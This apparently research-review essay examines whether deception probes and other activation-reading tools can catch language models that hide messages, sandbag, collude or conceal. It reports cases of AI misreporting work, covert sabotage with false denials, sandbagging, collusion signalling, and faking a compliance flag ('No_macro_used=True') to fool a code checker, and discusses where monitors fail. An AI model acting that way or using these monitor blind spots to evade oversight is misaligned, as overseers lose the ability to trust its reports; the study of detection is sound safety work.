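One benchmark, *AgentDecept*, does label concealment separately. Its language-model agents do everyday tasks under pressure that might lead them to misreport what they did. A judge model labels false claims as falsification. It labels a case as concealment when the agent leaves out an important fact it knew and the report implies completeness or should have disclosed that fact. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist as requested but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then reported the additions without mentioning the removals. Everything in such a report can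 be true, although Claude also marked the whole task as complete, which was arguably false. Across nine models, the judgments agreed on a type for 414 deceptive cases, of which 69 were concealment.

We can learn very little about those cases from the probe test, because 37 of its 39 deceptive transcripts involved falsification. At a 5% false-positive rate, the falsification probe caught all 37. A combined detector, which raised an alarm if any of the probes for falsification, concealment or evasive wording did, caught only 29 of the 39. It therefore missed at least eight falsification cases that the falsification probe caught alone, probably because the researchers had to use stricter thresholds to limit false alarms from the other two probes. Real examples of concealment were also so scarce that the researchers added invented dialogues to the training data.

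Tests of sabotage by AI agents give better evidence. In SHADE-Arena and a similar test, BashArena, an agent can work on its secret side task without saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on the two tests, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions. The method depends on the follow-up question described earlier, which leads the agent to falsely deny what it did.

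The wording of the question matters. BashArena asked specifically about a hidden side task because its runs were long and general questions produced false alarms. "Did you answer truthfully?" would be a poor question for detecting a hidden message, because the answer may be truthful even if it contains one.

These agents' prompts described the side task, though, so their false denials contradicted something they had read. This is close to the kind of falsehood Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probes on. A fine-tuned sender whose code exists only in its weights has no such instruction to contradict and, like the model that underperformed at maths, may not represent its denial as false.

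The loan-summary models described earlier are closer to hidden messages, because they conveyed applicants' nationality through tone. Smith and colleagues discuss Farquhar and colleagues' version, which learned to evade a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality. They are unsure whether a detector for strategic deception should flag it, because the model might be planning to fool the monitor or might have learned a habit of describing some applicants more critically. They think the habit is more likely. Probe scores for that model would be useful, but there don't seem to be any.

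In the blackjack experiments, probes detected covert signalling between agents, but Rose and colleagues had trained those probes on collusion. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found that such probes mostly detect the instruction to collude.

### Would a deception probe recognise a hidden message?

Lying and covert encoding can require some of the same reasoning. A model that falsely tells its manager it had no insider tip may represent what the manager knows and what would arouse suspicion. A model that deliberately hides a password in a letter so that the bank won't notice it has reason to represent the same things about the bank. If lying and hiding the password both use a common representation of misleading an observer, a probe trained on lies could respond to the password even though every sentence in the letter is true. Smith and colleagues call this the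 easy case for detectors and compare it to interrogation, which works on people to the extent that lying makes them stressed.

The successful transfers are consistent with a shared representation, but they could have happened without one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes could have responded to false statements in all three test settings, and Hollinsworth and colleagues introduced a false statement with their follow-up question. The failure on sycophantic lying is harder to explain if a single representation covers every way of misleading someone. Sycophancy might be a special case, however, because a model may agree with a user out of habit, without aiming to mislead.

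Habit is a more serious problem for fine-tuned senders, because a model that encodes by reflex may not represent a reader it is trying to fool. Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflexive forms of deception to have separate mechanisms, so even a perfect detector of strategic deception might miss them. To check for a reflex, they suggest changing what the other party believes and seeing whether the behaviour continues, which is much like Ward and colleagues' test of intention.

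A probe trained on lies could also respond weakly to covert encoding, and a threshold set for lies could hide this. Suppose a probe's score averages 0 for innocent replies, rises by 3 when the model says something it believes to be false, and rises by 1 when it aims to mislead someone. Scores form equally wide bell curves around these averages, and 1% of innocent replies score above the threshold of 2. Lies told to mislead average 4, and the probe catches about 99% of them. Truthful letters with a hidden password average 1, and the probe catches only about 12%. Its AUROC for distinguishing these letters from innocent replies would still be about 0.79. A researcher who reported only the recall would probably conclude that the probe had failed, although it was detecting the aim to mislead.

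A deception probe would probably score a model instructed to send hidden messages somewhat higher than an ordinary model, if only because the prompt mentions hiding and a monitor. There is much less reason to expect the probe to respond to a fine-tuned model that encodes messages by habit and writes true sentences.

### The missing experiment

A researcher could test this by training a deception probe on ordinary lies, fixing its weights and threshold, and running it on a sender. The sender should answer questions with checkable factual answers, so that the researcher can discard any reply containing a falsehood. The core of the test would be the four kinds of example proposed earlier for an intent probe: covert encoding, an openly requested acrostic, a secret that the model keeps to itself, and an open quotation.

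The test also needs plain lies from the same model. If the probe misses those, we can't conclude anything from its failure to flag hidden messages. This is a risk with small sender models, because Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family. Adding honest replies about fraud or espionage would show whether the probe responds to the topic of deception.

Another control would be a model that is told to hide a phrase and refuses. Mohsin and Rahman included agents that refused to collude in their collusion tests, and one of the published detectors they examined flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders. They produced the refusals by adding a sentence saying that the agent had decided not to take part, which a probe could also use to tell the two groups apart. For hidden messages, it would be better to give every model the same prompt and compare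 those that comply with those that refuse, if enough of them refuse.

| Replies that the probe flags | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Plain lies only | The probe detects false statements |
| Lies and covert encoding, but none of the controls | Lying and covert encoding share a representation of misleading someone |
| Covert encoding and refusals | The probe detects the instruction to hide |
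| Covert encoding and kept secrets | The probe detects secrecy, with or without a message |
| Covert encoding and open acrostics | The probe detects encoding or the odd wording it produces |
| None of them | The probe doesn't work on this model |

Anthropic's results suggest also comparing the probe with random directions. If the best of 1,000 random directions separates covert encoding from the controls about as well as the deception probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that lying and encoding have anything in common. The researcher should also run the test with and without a follow-up question about hidden messages, and record how likely the model is to admit to hiding one. If the probe responds only when the model falsely denies hiding a message, it can still be useful, but it isn't detecting the encoding directly.

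Measuring the probe's recall doesn't require an enormous sample. If the probe flags none of 300 covertly encoded replies, its recall on similar replies is very likely below about 1%. Setting the threshold would still require a much larger sample of innocent replies.

The same test should then use a fine-tuned sender like Westphal and colleagues', whose prompts don't need to mention hiding. The researcher couldn't reuse Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, because the sender, Llama 3.1 8B, has shorter activation vectors than the 70B model the probe was trained on. They would have to train a new probe on the sender's own lies, then compare the sender's letters with those of a copy fine-tuned on the same kind of letters without a code. If the probe detects the sender's lies and an instructed model's hidden messages but not the sender's hidden messages, the sender is probably encoding by reflex.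 A deception probe would then be of no use against the contractor's model, even though someone with the key could still read the passwords in its letters.

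## Is the probe reading intent or only the prompt?

In most experiments on deception and collusion, researchers tell the model to misbehave and label each example by the instruction they gave. A model has to represent an instruction to follow it, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman found that collusion probes mostly detect the instruction. Such a probe might miss the contractor's model in the bank's case, because that model's prompts needn't mention hiding.

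Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the labels "told to deceive" and "deceived" agree. Suppose half of the prompts ask for deception, and the model deceives at rate d₁ when told to and at rate d₀ when told to be honest. The share of cases in which the labels agree is

½[(1 − d₀) + d₁]

If a model encodes a message exactly when told to, the label for the instruction and the label for the behaviour agree in every example, so no test on those examples can show which one the probe has learned. Suppose instead that half the prompts ask for encoding, and the model encodes a phrase in 53% of those cases and never otherwise. The labels would then agree in 76.5% of all cases, and only the other 23.5% could show whether the probe follows the instruction or the behaviour. A model that often fails or refuses is therefore more useful for testing a probe than one that always complies.

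Payload probes have a similar problem, because a secret in the prompt leaves traces in the activations whether or not the model is sending it. Westphal and colleagues therefore compared their sender models with base models.

### Sandbagging with and without an instruction

A probe can score well when the prompt itself reveals the answer. An informal experiment tested this on three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 32 pairs of prompts. In one pair, both prompts asked "What is 15 * 23?", but one first warned that the model's deployment depended on not appearing too capable, while the other came from a user who was just curious. Linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt classified 90% to 96% of held-out prompts correctly.

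The labels described the prompts, and the results for Gemma-2-9B suggest that the probe was reading the prompts rather than the model's intent. In a separate test, Gemma sandbagged only 40% of the time before any attempt to change its behaviour. If that rate also held for the warning prompts, and Gemma never sandbagged for curious users, Jayabahu's formula implies that a probe that detected actual sandbagging would match the labels 70% of the time. This probe matched them 90% of the time. It worked best at the fourth of 42 layers, where Jayabahu's probes could read a fact stated in the prompt but not one that Gemma had to work out. On trickier innocent prompts, some containing the word "sandbag", the probe raised false alarms 22% of the time.

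*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports tests of probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and the model's written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers routinely do this filtering when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output, so a comparison that filters only the monitor's text would unfairly favour the probe.

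The researchers also trained model organisms, which are models made to misbehave on purpose, to show the behaviour without putting it into words. For bias, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58 on the model organisms. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, barely better than guessing.

This is consistent with the 90% to 96% accuracy in the informal experiment. Those probes had to recognise a prompt that encouraged sandbagging, whereas the organisms were trained to sandbag without saying so. The experimenter gave the probes only about a 30% chance of catching sandbagging that a model had learned in training.

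However, an AUROC of 0.51 doesn't prove that a probe can't detect intent. The model organisms may have learned to answer badly without any intent for the probe to detect, or fine-tuning may have changed how they represent sandbagging.

Cedar, the model in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* whose probe scores rose when it sandbagged, is a partial exception. It had learned to imitate a weaker model and was not instructed to underperform. The probes' training examples, however, came from instructions to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores stayed high even when the researchers accounted for whether its answers were right. But probes also reacted to double negatives, which the team that built the models had planted in a harmless model to cause false alarms.

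### Lies that nobody asked for

A detector's overall score can hide a difference in how well it detects instructed and uninstructed behaviour. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on the activations of two Llama models and reported overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98. Most of the lies in the test set came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive. The researchers also compared each lie with a truthful answer from the same example. The detectors scored the lie higher in 90% to 100% of pairs when the lie was instructed, but in only 53% to 72% when it wasn't.

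At the threshold in use, the detectors flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's. This was hard to see in the overall scores because only 4% of the larger model's lies were uninstructed. A detector that caught every instructed lie and 2% of the uninstructed ones would still have an overall recall of 96%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle ones that misled by omission, euphemism or selective framing. Several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. This is a fair defence of a lie detector, but it is less reassuring for anyone hoping to catch hidden messages in truthful letters.

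*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports more encouraging results. Llama-3.1-70B received scenarios that gave it an incentive to deceive but no instruction to, and a judge model labelled its responses. A probe trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on these responses, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on uninstructed ones. The 0.918 was the best result for transfer from instructed to uninstructed deception among the several combinations of token positions the researcher tried.

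Probes trained and tested at the last token of these uninstructed prompts reached only 0.604. They could therefore detect little from the prompts alone, and most of what the better probes detected must have appeared while the model was writing. Even that may not be intent, because each prompt stated the true facts and the probe could have been responding to an answer that contradicted or omitted them.

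### A hidden solution that came from the prompt

A probe that reads only the model's reply can still detect work the model did on the prompt. In another informal experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to chat about an everyday subject, such as the Moon, while secretly solving a pair of linear equations given in its instructions. Alongside it, they trained a translator, a small network that reads the model's last-layer vectors over the chat and tries to write out the solution from them. The translator produced step-by-step solutions that were almost right. The solution was hidden in the activations rather than encoded in the words, so this was not steganography in the ordinary sense.

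The translator's solution may not show that the model was working on the equations while it chatted, because the solution depended heavily on the activations at the line break that ends the equations. The researchers tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run. They ran the original model on the same instructions and copied its activations at parts of the equations into the fine-tuned model. When they replaced everything except the line break, the translator still produced a solution, though with garbled numbers, but when they replaced only the line break, it no longer produced a coherent solution.

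The model had therefore done most of the computation before it began to chat, and it used the results at later tokens. This also explains some odd lines in the translated solutions, such as "48 / 6 = -2", where the arithmetic is wrong but −2 is the right answer to the problem. The researchers then tried to make the model do this computation during the chat by penalising changes to the activations over the equations. Training became unstable, and patching gave the same results as before.

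Even when a probe recovers a password from the activations over one of the bank's letters, the password may be only a copy carried forward from the prompt.

### What control tasks can and cannot rule out

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* introduced control tasks, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. Because the flexible probe could memorise most of the random labels, its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

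*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are nothing like real language, because they give a word the same label everywhere, even one such as "love" that can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were substantially less accurate on random labels when used on a random model's activations instead of a trained model's. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

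A probe can pass the control task by detecting the instruction to encode a hidden message, without detecting any intent to do so. The instruction is a real feature of the activations, so a probe that reads it can do well on the true labels and badly on random ones.

Shuffling the true labels within groups is a better control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it for probes that predict which of a model's intermediate states will lead to success. A probe could score well just by working out a state's position in the reasoning and predicting that position's usual success rate. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

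For encoding, the control would shuffle labels among replies to the same instruction. Suppose a forcefully worded instruction leads to encoding 90% of the time and a vague one 10% of the time, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detected only the wording would have an AUROC of 0.90. A probe trained on the shuffled labels would also reach about 0.90, and this match would show that the first probe was detecting the instruction. The control works only if the same wording sometimes leads to encoding and sometimes doesn't.

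### Matching the words or removing them

A probe can also rely on telltale words. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious requests and found that removing the words that best predicted the label lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper interprets this as reliance on keywords, but losing those words alone should have lowered the AUROC only to about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked the benign prompt above the malicious one in nearly every comparison, so something left in the edited prompts must have pushed its scores the wrong way. The paper proposes training on pairs of benign and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary, which did substantially better in a small pilot study.

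A prompt's format can also confound a probe. Some researchers have used probes as evidence that models can detect when they are being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used a two-by-two dataset and rewritten prompts to separate whether a prompt is a test from whether it is formatted like one. The probes mostly responded to the structured format of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts.

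It is difficult to match the wording of two prompts when the wording also causes the behaviour. Jayabahu tried this with one instruction to deceive, but the matched versions produced deception in only 56% to 59% of cases, compared with 80.5% for the original. Any difference in probe scores could therefore have come from the difference in behaviour. At the last token of the prompt, no experiment can hold the text fixed and vary the behaviour, because the prompt completely determines the activations there.

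Another option is to train on cases where the instruction and the behaviour conflict. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* examined an older lie probe that scored 0.899 on false answers given in character, but 0.105 on a test designed to expose confusion between lying and compliance. The paper's own probe was also trained on answers that conflict with the instructions. For hidden messages, the training set could include replies that carry a message when the prompt asks for plain text, and plain replies when the prompt asks for a message. The researcher would have to write some of these replies and feed them to the model, so the probe might learn how the model reads encoded text rather than what it does when writing it.

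A researcher can remove the instruction in two ways. One is to discard the activations over the instruction and keep those over the reply, but the reply's activations can still carry information about the instruction, as happened with the hidden equations. The other is to delete the instruction and run the finished reply through the model again. This removes the instruction completely, but it also removes the model's reason for encoding. The new activations show how the model processes the text when nobody has asked it to hide anything, which may be very different from what it computed while writing.

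A model organism that needs no instruction avoids these problems, but its training creates others. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that training a model directly to underperform may leave it without a robust concept of itself as sandbagging. A model that reasons its way to sandbagging might be easier to detect, or harder if it adapts to the tests. Similarly, a sender trained directly on a code could lack a robust concept of itself as hiding messages.

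### Adding and removing the probe's direction

Causal tests change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes too. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, a researcher can add it to an activation vector h or remove it:

adding: h′ = h + αŵ

removing: h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

α sets the strength of the push. If removing the direction stops the sender from encoding messages but leaves its ordinary writing intact, the sender was probably using that direction, or something closely tied to it, to encode. If the sender still encodes messages, the probe may have been reading a copy of information that the sender wasn't using.

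Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Amnesic Probing* why a high probe score can't replace this test. They worked with BERT, a model that predicts words from the text around them. They trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no classifier could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

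| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT relied on part-of-speech information to predict words. A probe could also easily find where phrases start, but removing that information did not affect BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it at an earlier layer. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. Without this random control, the damage could be mistaken for evidence that BERT relied on grammatical relations.

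Steering a model along random directions can also change its honesty. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steering against fabrication directions turned 97% or 86% of uninstructed fabrications into honest answers, depending on where the direction came from. Random directions of the same strength did so 35% of the time on average. The paper tested only a small number of scenarios. Without the random-direction control, about a third of the change would have been mistaken for evidence about deception.

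A direction that predicts behaviour well may still control it poorly. Jayabahu steered a model that had been told to deceive and measured how often it answered truthfully when the secret bit was 1. Steering along the direction that best predicted the truth moved this rate only between 37% and 52%, while steering along a less reliable predictor moved it between 16% and 93%. *Position* concludes that a feature can still be useful for detection when steering with it fails, though the failure weakens claims about what causes the behaviour.

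If the prompt asks for encoding, even a successful causal test can't separate intent from the instruction, because removing the model's representation of the instruction would stop the encoding just as removing an intention would. The test therefore needs a model that encodes messages without being told to. Even then, the probe's direction might control only which half of the vocabulary the next word comes from. Removing it would scramble the hidden message, but that would be evidence of an encoding mechanism, not of an aim to escape notice. To detect that aim, a researcher would have to vary whether the model had anything to gain from hiding the message, and check that activation along the direction changed with the incentive as well as with the encoding.

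### When a detector doesn't need to read intent

Someone who only wants to stop a leak may not need to know whether a probe reads intent or only the prompt. In *I've Decided to Leak* (2025), linear probes predicted, before a model wrote anything, whether it would reveal its confidential system prompt. Their AUROC was at least 0.90, even on new system prompts and new attacks. The probes may have detected effective attacks rather than a decision to leak, but an operator could use them to block the leak either way. *Position* also says that evidence about behaviour alone can justify monitoring, and it calls for interventions only when researchers make claims about causes or intentions.

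This defence holds when the clue the probe relies on is also present in the cases that matter. If users of a public chatbot ask it to hide messages from a monitor, the request is in the prompt, so a probe that recognises such requests could catch many of them. The probe would still have to outperform an ordinary text classifier, which could use the same prompts without access to the activations. The defence fails for the contractor's model if its prompts look like those for ordinary customer letters. A probe that had learned to recognise instructions would then miss the passwords, even if it had scored well in the laboratory.

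The clue must also be rare in innocent use. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) trained a probe to detect the moment when an AI agent gives in to another agent's request and leaks a protected secret. The researchers describe the most direct next step as a detector that can tell a forbidden disclosure from a permitted one of the same value. For example, a bank may legitimately send a customer a temporary password, and a probe that flagged every such message would be of little use. The leaks in these tests were exact copies of the secret, so a simple output filter would have caught them. The researchers did not test encoded leaks, where they say a probe would matter most.

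## Can other ways of reading activations reveal what probes miss?

To train a probe, developers must first decide what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. A probe trained on acrostics may therefore miss a model that hides passwords in some other way. Newer methods try to describe what an activation contains without labelled examples of the behaviour. They produce lists of words, sets of learned features, paragraphs of English, or answers to questions. Only the method that produces word lists appears to have been tested on models exchanging hidden messages, and the most detailed results are for the model receiving the message.

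### Words a model is disposed to use

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates an activation into the words it tends to make a model write, either immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a tiny change to an activation h would alter the last layer's activations at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts, which gave one matrix J for each layer. The lens multiplies h by J and then applies the model's own final step, a rescaling and a matrix W that gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

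word scores = W · norm(J·h)

Averaging filters out effects peculiar to one text and leaves the words that an activation would make more likely in many contexts.

The lens can reveal work that never appears in the text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In another test, the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "The soldier marched into the night", and the lens showed "fight" before the model began that line. When the researchers replaced the activations' component for "fight" with one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. An acrostic requires similar planning, so the lens might show which letters a sender was working towards.

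*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) applied the lens to Rose and colleagues' blackjack game, in which one agent signals the card count to another through innocent-looking table talk. The count could fall in a negative, neutral or "hot" range. By the end of the sender's message, the lens found words typical of the correct range in the receiver's activations in 41% to 62% of hands, depending on the range. When the same player read the same message under honest instructions, it found them in at most 10% of hands.

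They also swapped the receiver's components for "hot" and "negative" at every token except the one that produces the answer. The receiver then read 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Swapping the components for random pairs of words had no such effect. The receiver therefore decoded the signal at least partly by using representations that the lens can identify. This doesn't show that the sender used them to encode the signal.

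Molinari and Bettineschi looked for evidence of the colluders' aims by reading agents' activations in other tasks, just before the agents replied. Words connected with misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in 86 of 100 colluders, and in 33 of the same agents under honest instructions. An alarm based on this word list would flag a third of honest agents. Concealment words alone appeared in only 14 colluders and one honest agent. The colluders had been told to collude, so many of these words could have come from the instruction. Words of remorse, which appeared in 51 colluders and three honest agents, are harder to explain that way.

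Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector that needs no labels. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. Its average AUROC across four models was 0.991 on the blackjack game, compared with 0.999 for trained probes. On tasks that gave the agents different roles, it fell to 0.519, barely better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.729. The method also needs activations from both ends of the conversation, and the bank has only the sender's.

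### Does encoding have to pass through the J-space?

Each token has its own direction in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that can be produced by combining a small number of these directions, usually up to 25. The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activations, so encoding could in principle happen outside the J-space.

Deliberate use of a code probably depends on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its ability to decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The test involved decoding rather than encoding, and Caesar cipher text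 is visibly scrambled, unlike a hidden message. Still, a model has to do similar work to apply an unfamiliar code on request.

Practised behaviour can bypass the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but the lens showed no numbers, and changing the count in the J-space didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same change altered the answer. A sender trained on thousands of examples of a code might likewise choose words from the correct half of the vocabulary without using the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens could miss well-practised misbehaviour in general.

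Some parts of a code may also not correspond to any single token. The lens shows only single tokens, so a password such as "xqvz" might appear in fragments, if at all. No ordinary word describes a secret boundary through embedding space, like the one in Westphal and colleagues' keyed schemes.

Even if the password appears, the model may not be using it. While Sonnet 4.5 worked on a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether or not the task involved naming the language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers to questions about the language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

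Swapping one letter's representation for another's could test whether encoding passes through the J-space, though no such experiment seems to have been published. Suppose the lens shows the letter "b" while one of Westphal and colleagues' senders encodes "abcd". A researcher could replace the component for "b" with the one for "k" and decode the reply with the key. If the decoded message is "akcd", the sender was using that representation to encode the letter. If it is still "abcd", the lens was probably showing a copy that the sender didn't need.

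The lens has had some success with fine-tuned models whose prompts don't mention deception. Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and forced each reply to begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed terms such as "fake" and "secretly", which were essentially absent from a comparison model. However, the terms had already appeared after the model was trained on invented documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may reflect those documents rather than a plan. Senders trained only on prompts and encoded replies get no such documents, so the lens might find nothing comparable in them.

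### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder also breaks an activation into named parts, but it learns the parts from data instead of using one for each word. It approximates an activation as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a learned direction called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. Training adjusts the features so that they rebuild activations accurately while nearly all the strengths are zero. Afterwards, a person or another model names each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

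Sparse autoencoders can be trained without labelled examples, but an auditor still needs them to test what a feature detects. A feature might be named "concealment" because of the texts that activate it, which could include spy novels as well as cases where the model itself was hiding something. If the feature became active while a model wrote a suspicious letter, the auditor would have to check whether it was also active when the model kept a secret, wrote an acrostic that a user had openly requested, or wrote an honest letter about fraud.

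The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model exploited supposed biases in the program that scored its answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic data had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but the agent found none for the underlying objective. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, auditing agents succeeded only when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents that had taught the model about these biases. A bank would need similar data from the contractor it suspects.

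Features are more useful for tracing a computation. Claude Opus 4.6 once reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged tool returned 492. Features for "ends in 91", from the model's own earlier calculation, outweighed those for "ends in 92". A similar analysis might trace how a password in the prompt affects each word choice, but nobody seems to have tried this on a sender.

### Activations turned into English

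A natural language autoencoder replaces the features with a written description. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. If z is the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training reduces the average of

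‖h − R(z)‖²

The usual score is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstructor recovers. It is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation exactly. The autoencoders in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests scored 0.6 to 0.8. A 32-bit payload could easily be in the part they missed, because training does little to make the verbalizer mention information that barely affects the score.

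The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a hidden code, since training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not people can understand the description. The researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude, which helped keep the descriptions readable. In some early runs without these summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction score improved. To look for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of steganography.

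Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety and ability tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as aware if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary programming sessions, two out of 50 (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured awareness, as one would expect if the descriptions were tracking the model's suspicions.

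Randomly sampling tokens can miss a brief signal. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own writing did. If a plan to encode a message showed up at only 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time.

An audit of Claude Mythos Preview came closer to detecting an intent to escape notice. The model was told not to use macros but used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the verbalizer's descriptions included the phrase "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Nobody had asked the model to hide anything, which makes this better evidence than most tests that instruct a model to hide something. But the verbalizer might have inferred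 a motive from the false line, which was visible in the code. The model also wasn't encoding a message, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't test one that was.

The descriptions often contain invented details. The Decoder reports that claims about the general topic of a text were right about 64% of the time, while specific quotations or numbers were right only 24% of the time. A mention of the password "abcd" would therefore be among the least reliable kinds of detail, although a bank that planted the password could check it. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. No equivalent accuracy figures exist for claims about what the model is thinking, because nobody knows the correct answers.

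Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description either, because a description can be specific enough to identify an activation without explaining what it represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than that system did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the rebuilt activation comes from a model reading a description, which is a different task from the one that produced the original.

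Researchers can test a description by editing it. When asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one if its system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public service. Researchers could test a sender in the same way, by editing the description to say that nobody was monitoring the letters and checking whether the encoding stopped.

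### Questions about an activation

An auditor with a particular suspicion can use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which it had to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle's answers revealed both the word and the goal of the game, even though the oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

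This resembles the bank's problem because the Taboo model's weights store its secret, just as a fine-tuned sender's weights store its code. But the secret "tree" is a single word that affects the content of everything the model writes, while a rule for splitting the vocabulary may have no name and affect only the choice between similar words. An oracle might therefore recover a password more easily than the rule used to encode it.

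It can also be hard to tell whether an oracle is reading anything beyond the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding words from an activation and answer from those alone. If it worked out "tree" from the model's hints, a person reading the hints might have too. For hidden messages, a fair comparison would be to give another language model the full letter and ask it the same question. An oracle that did better would be using something the other model had missed in the text.

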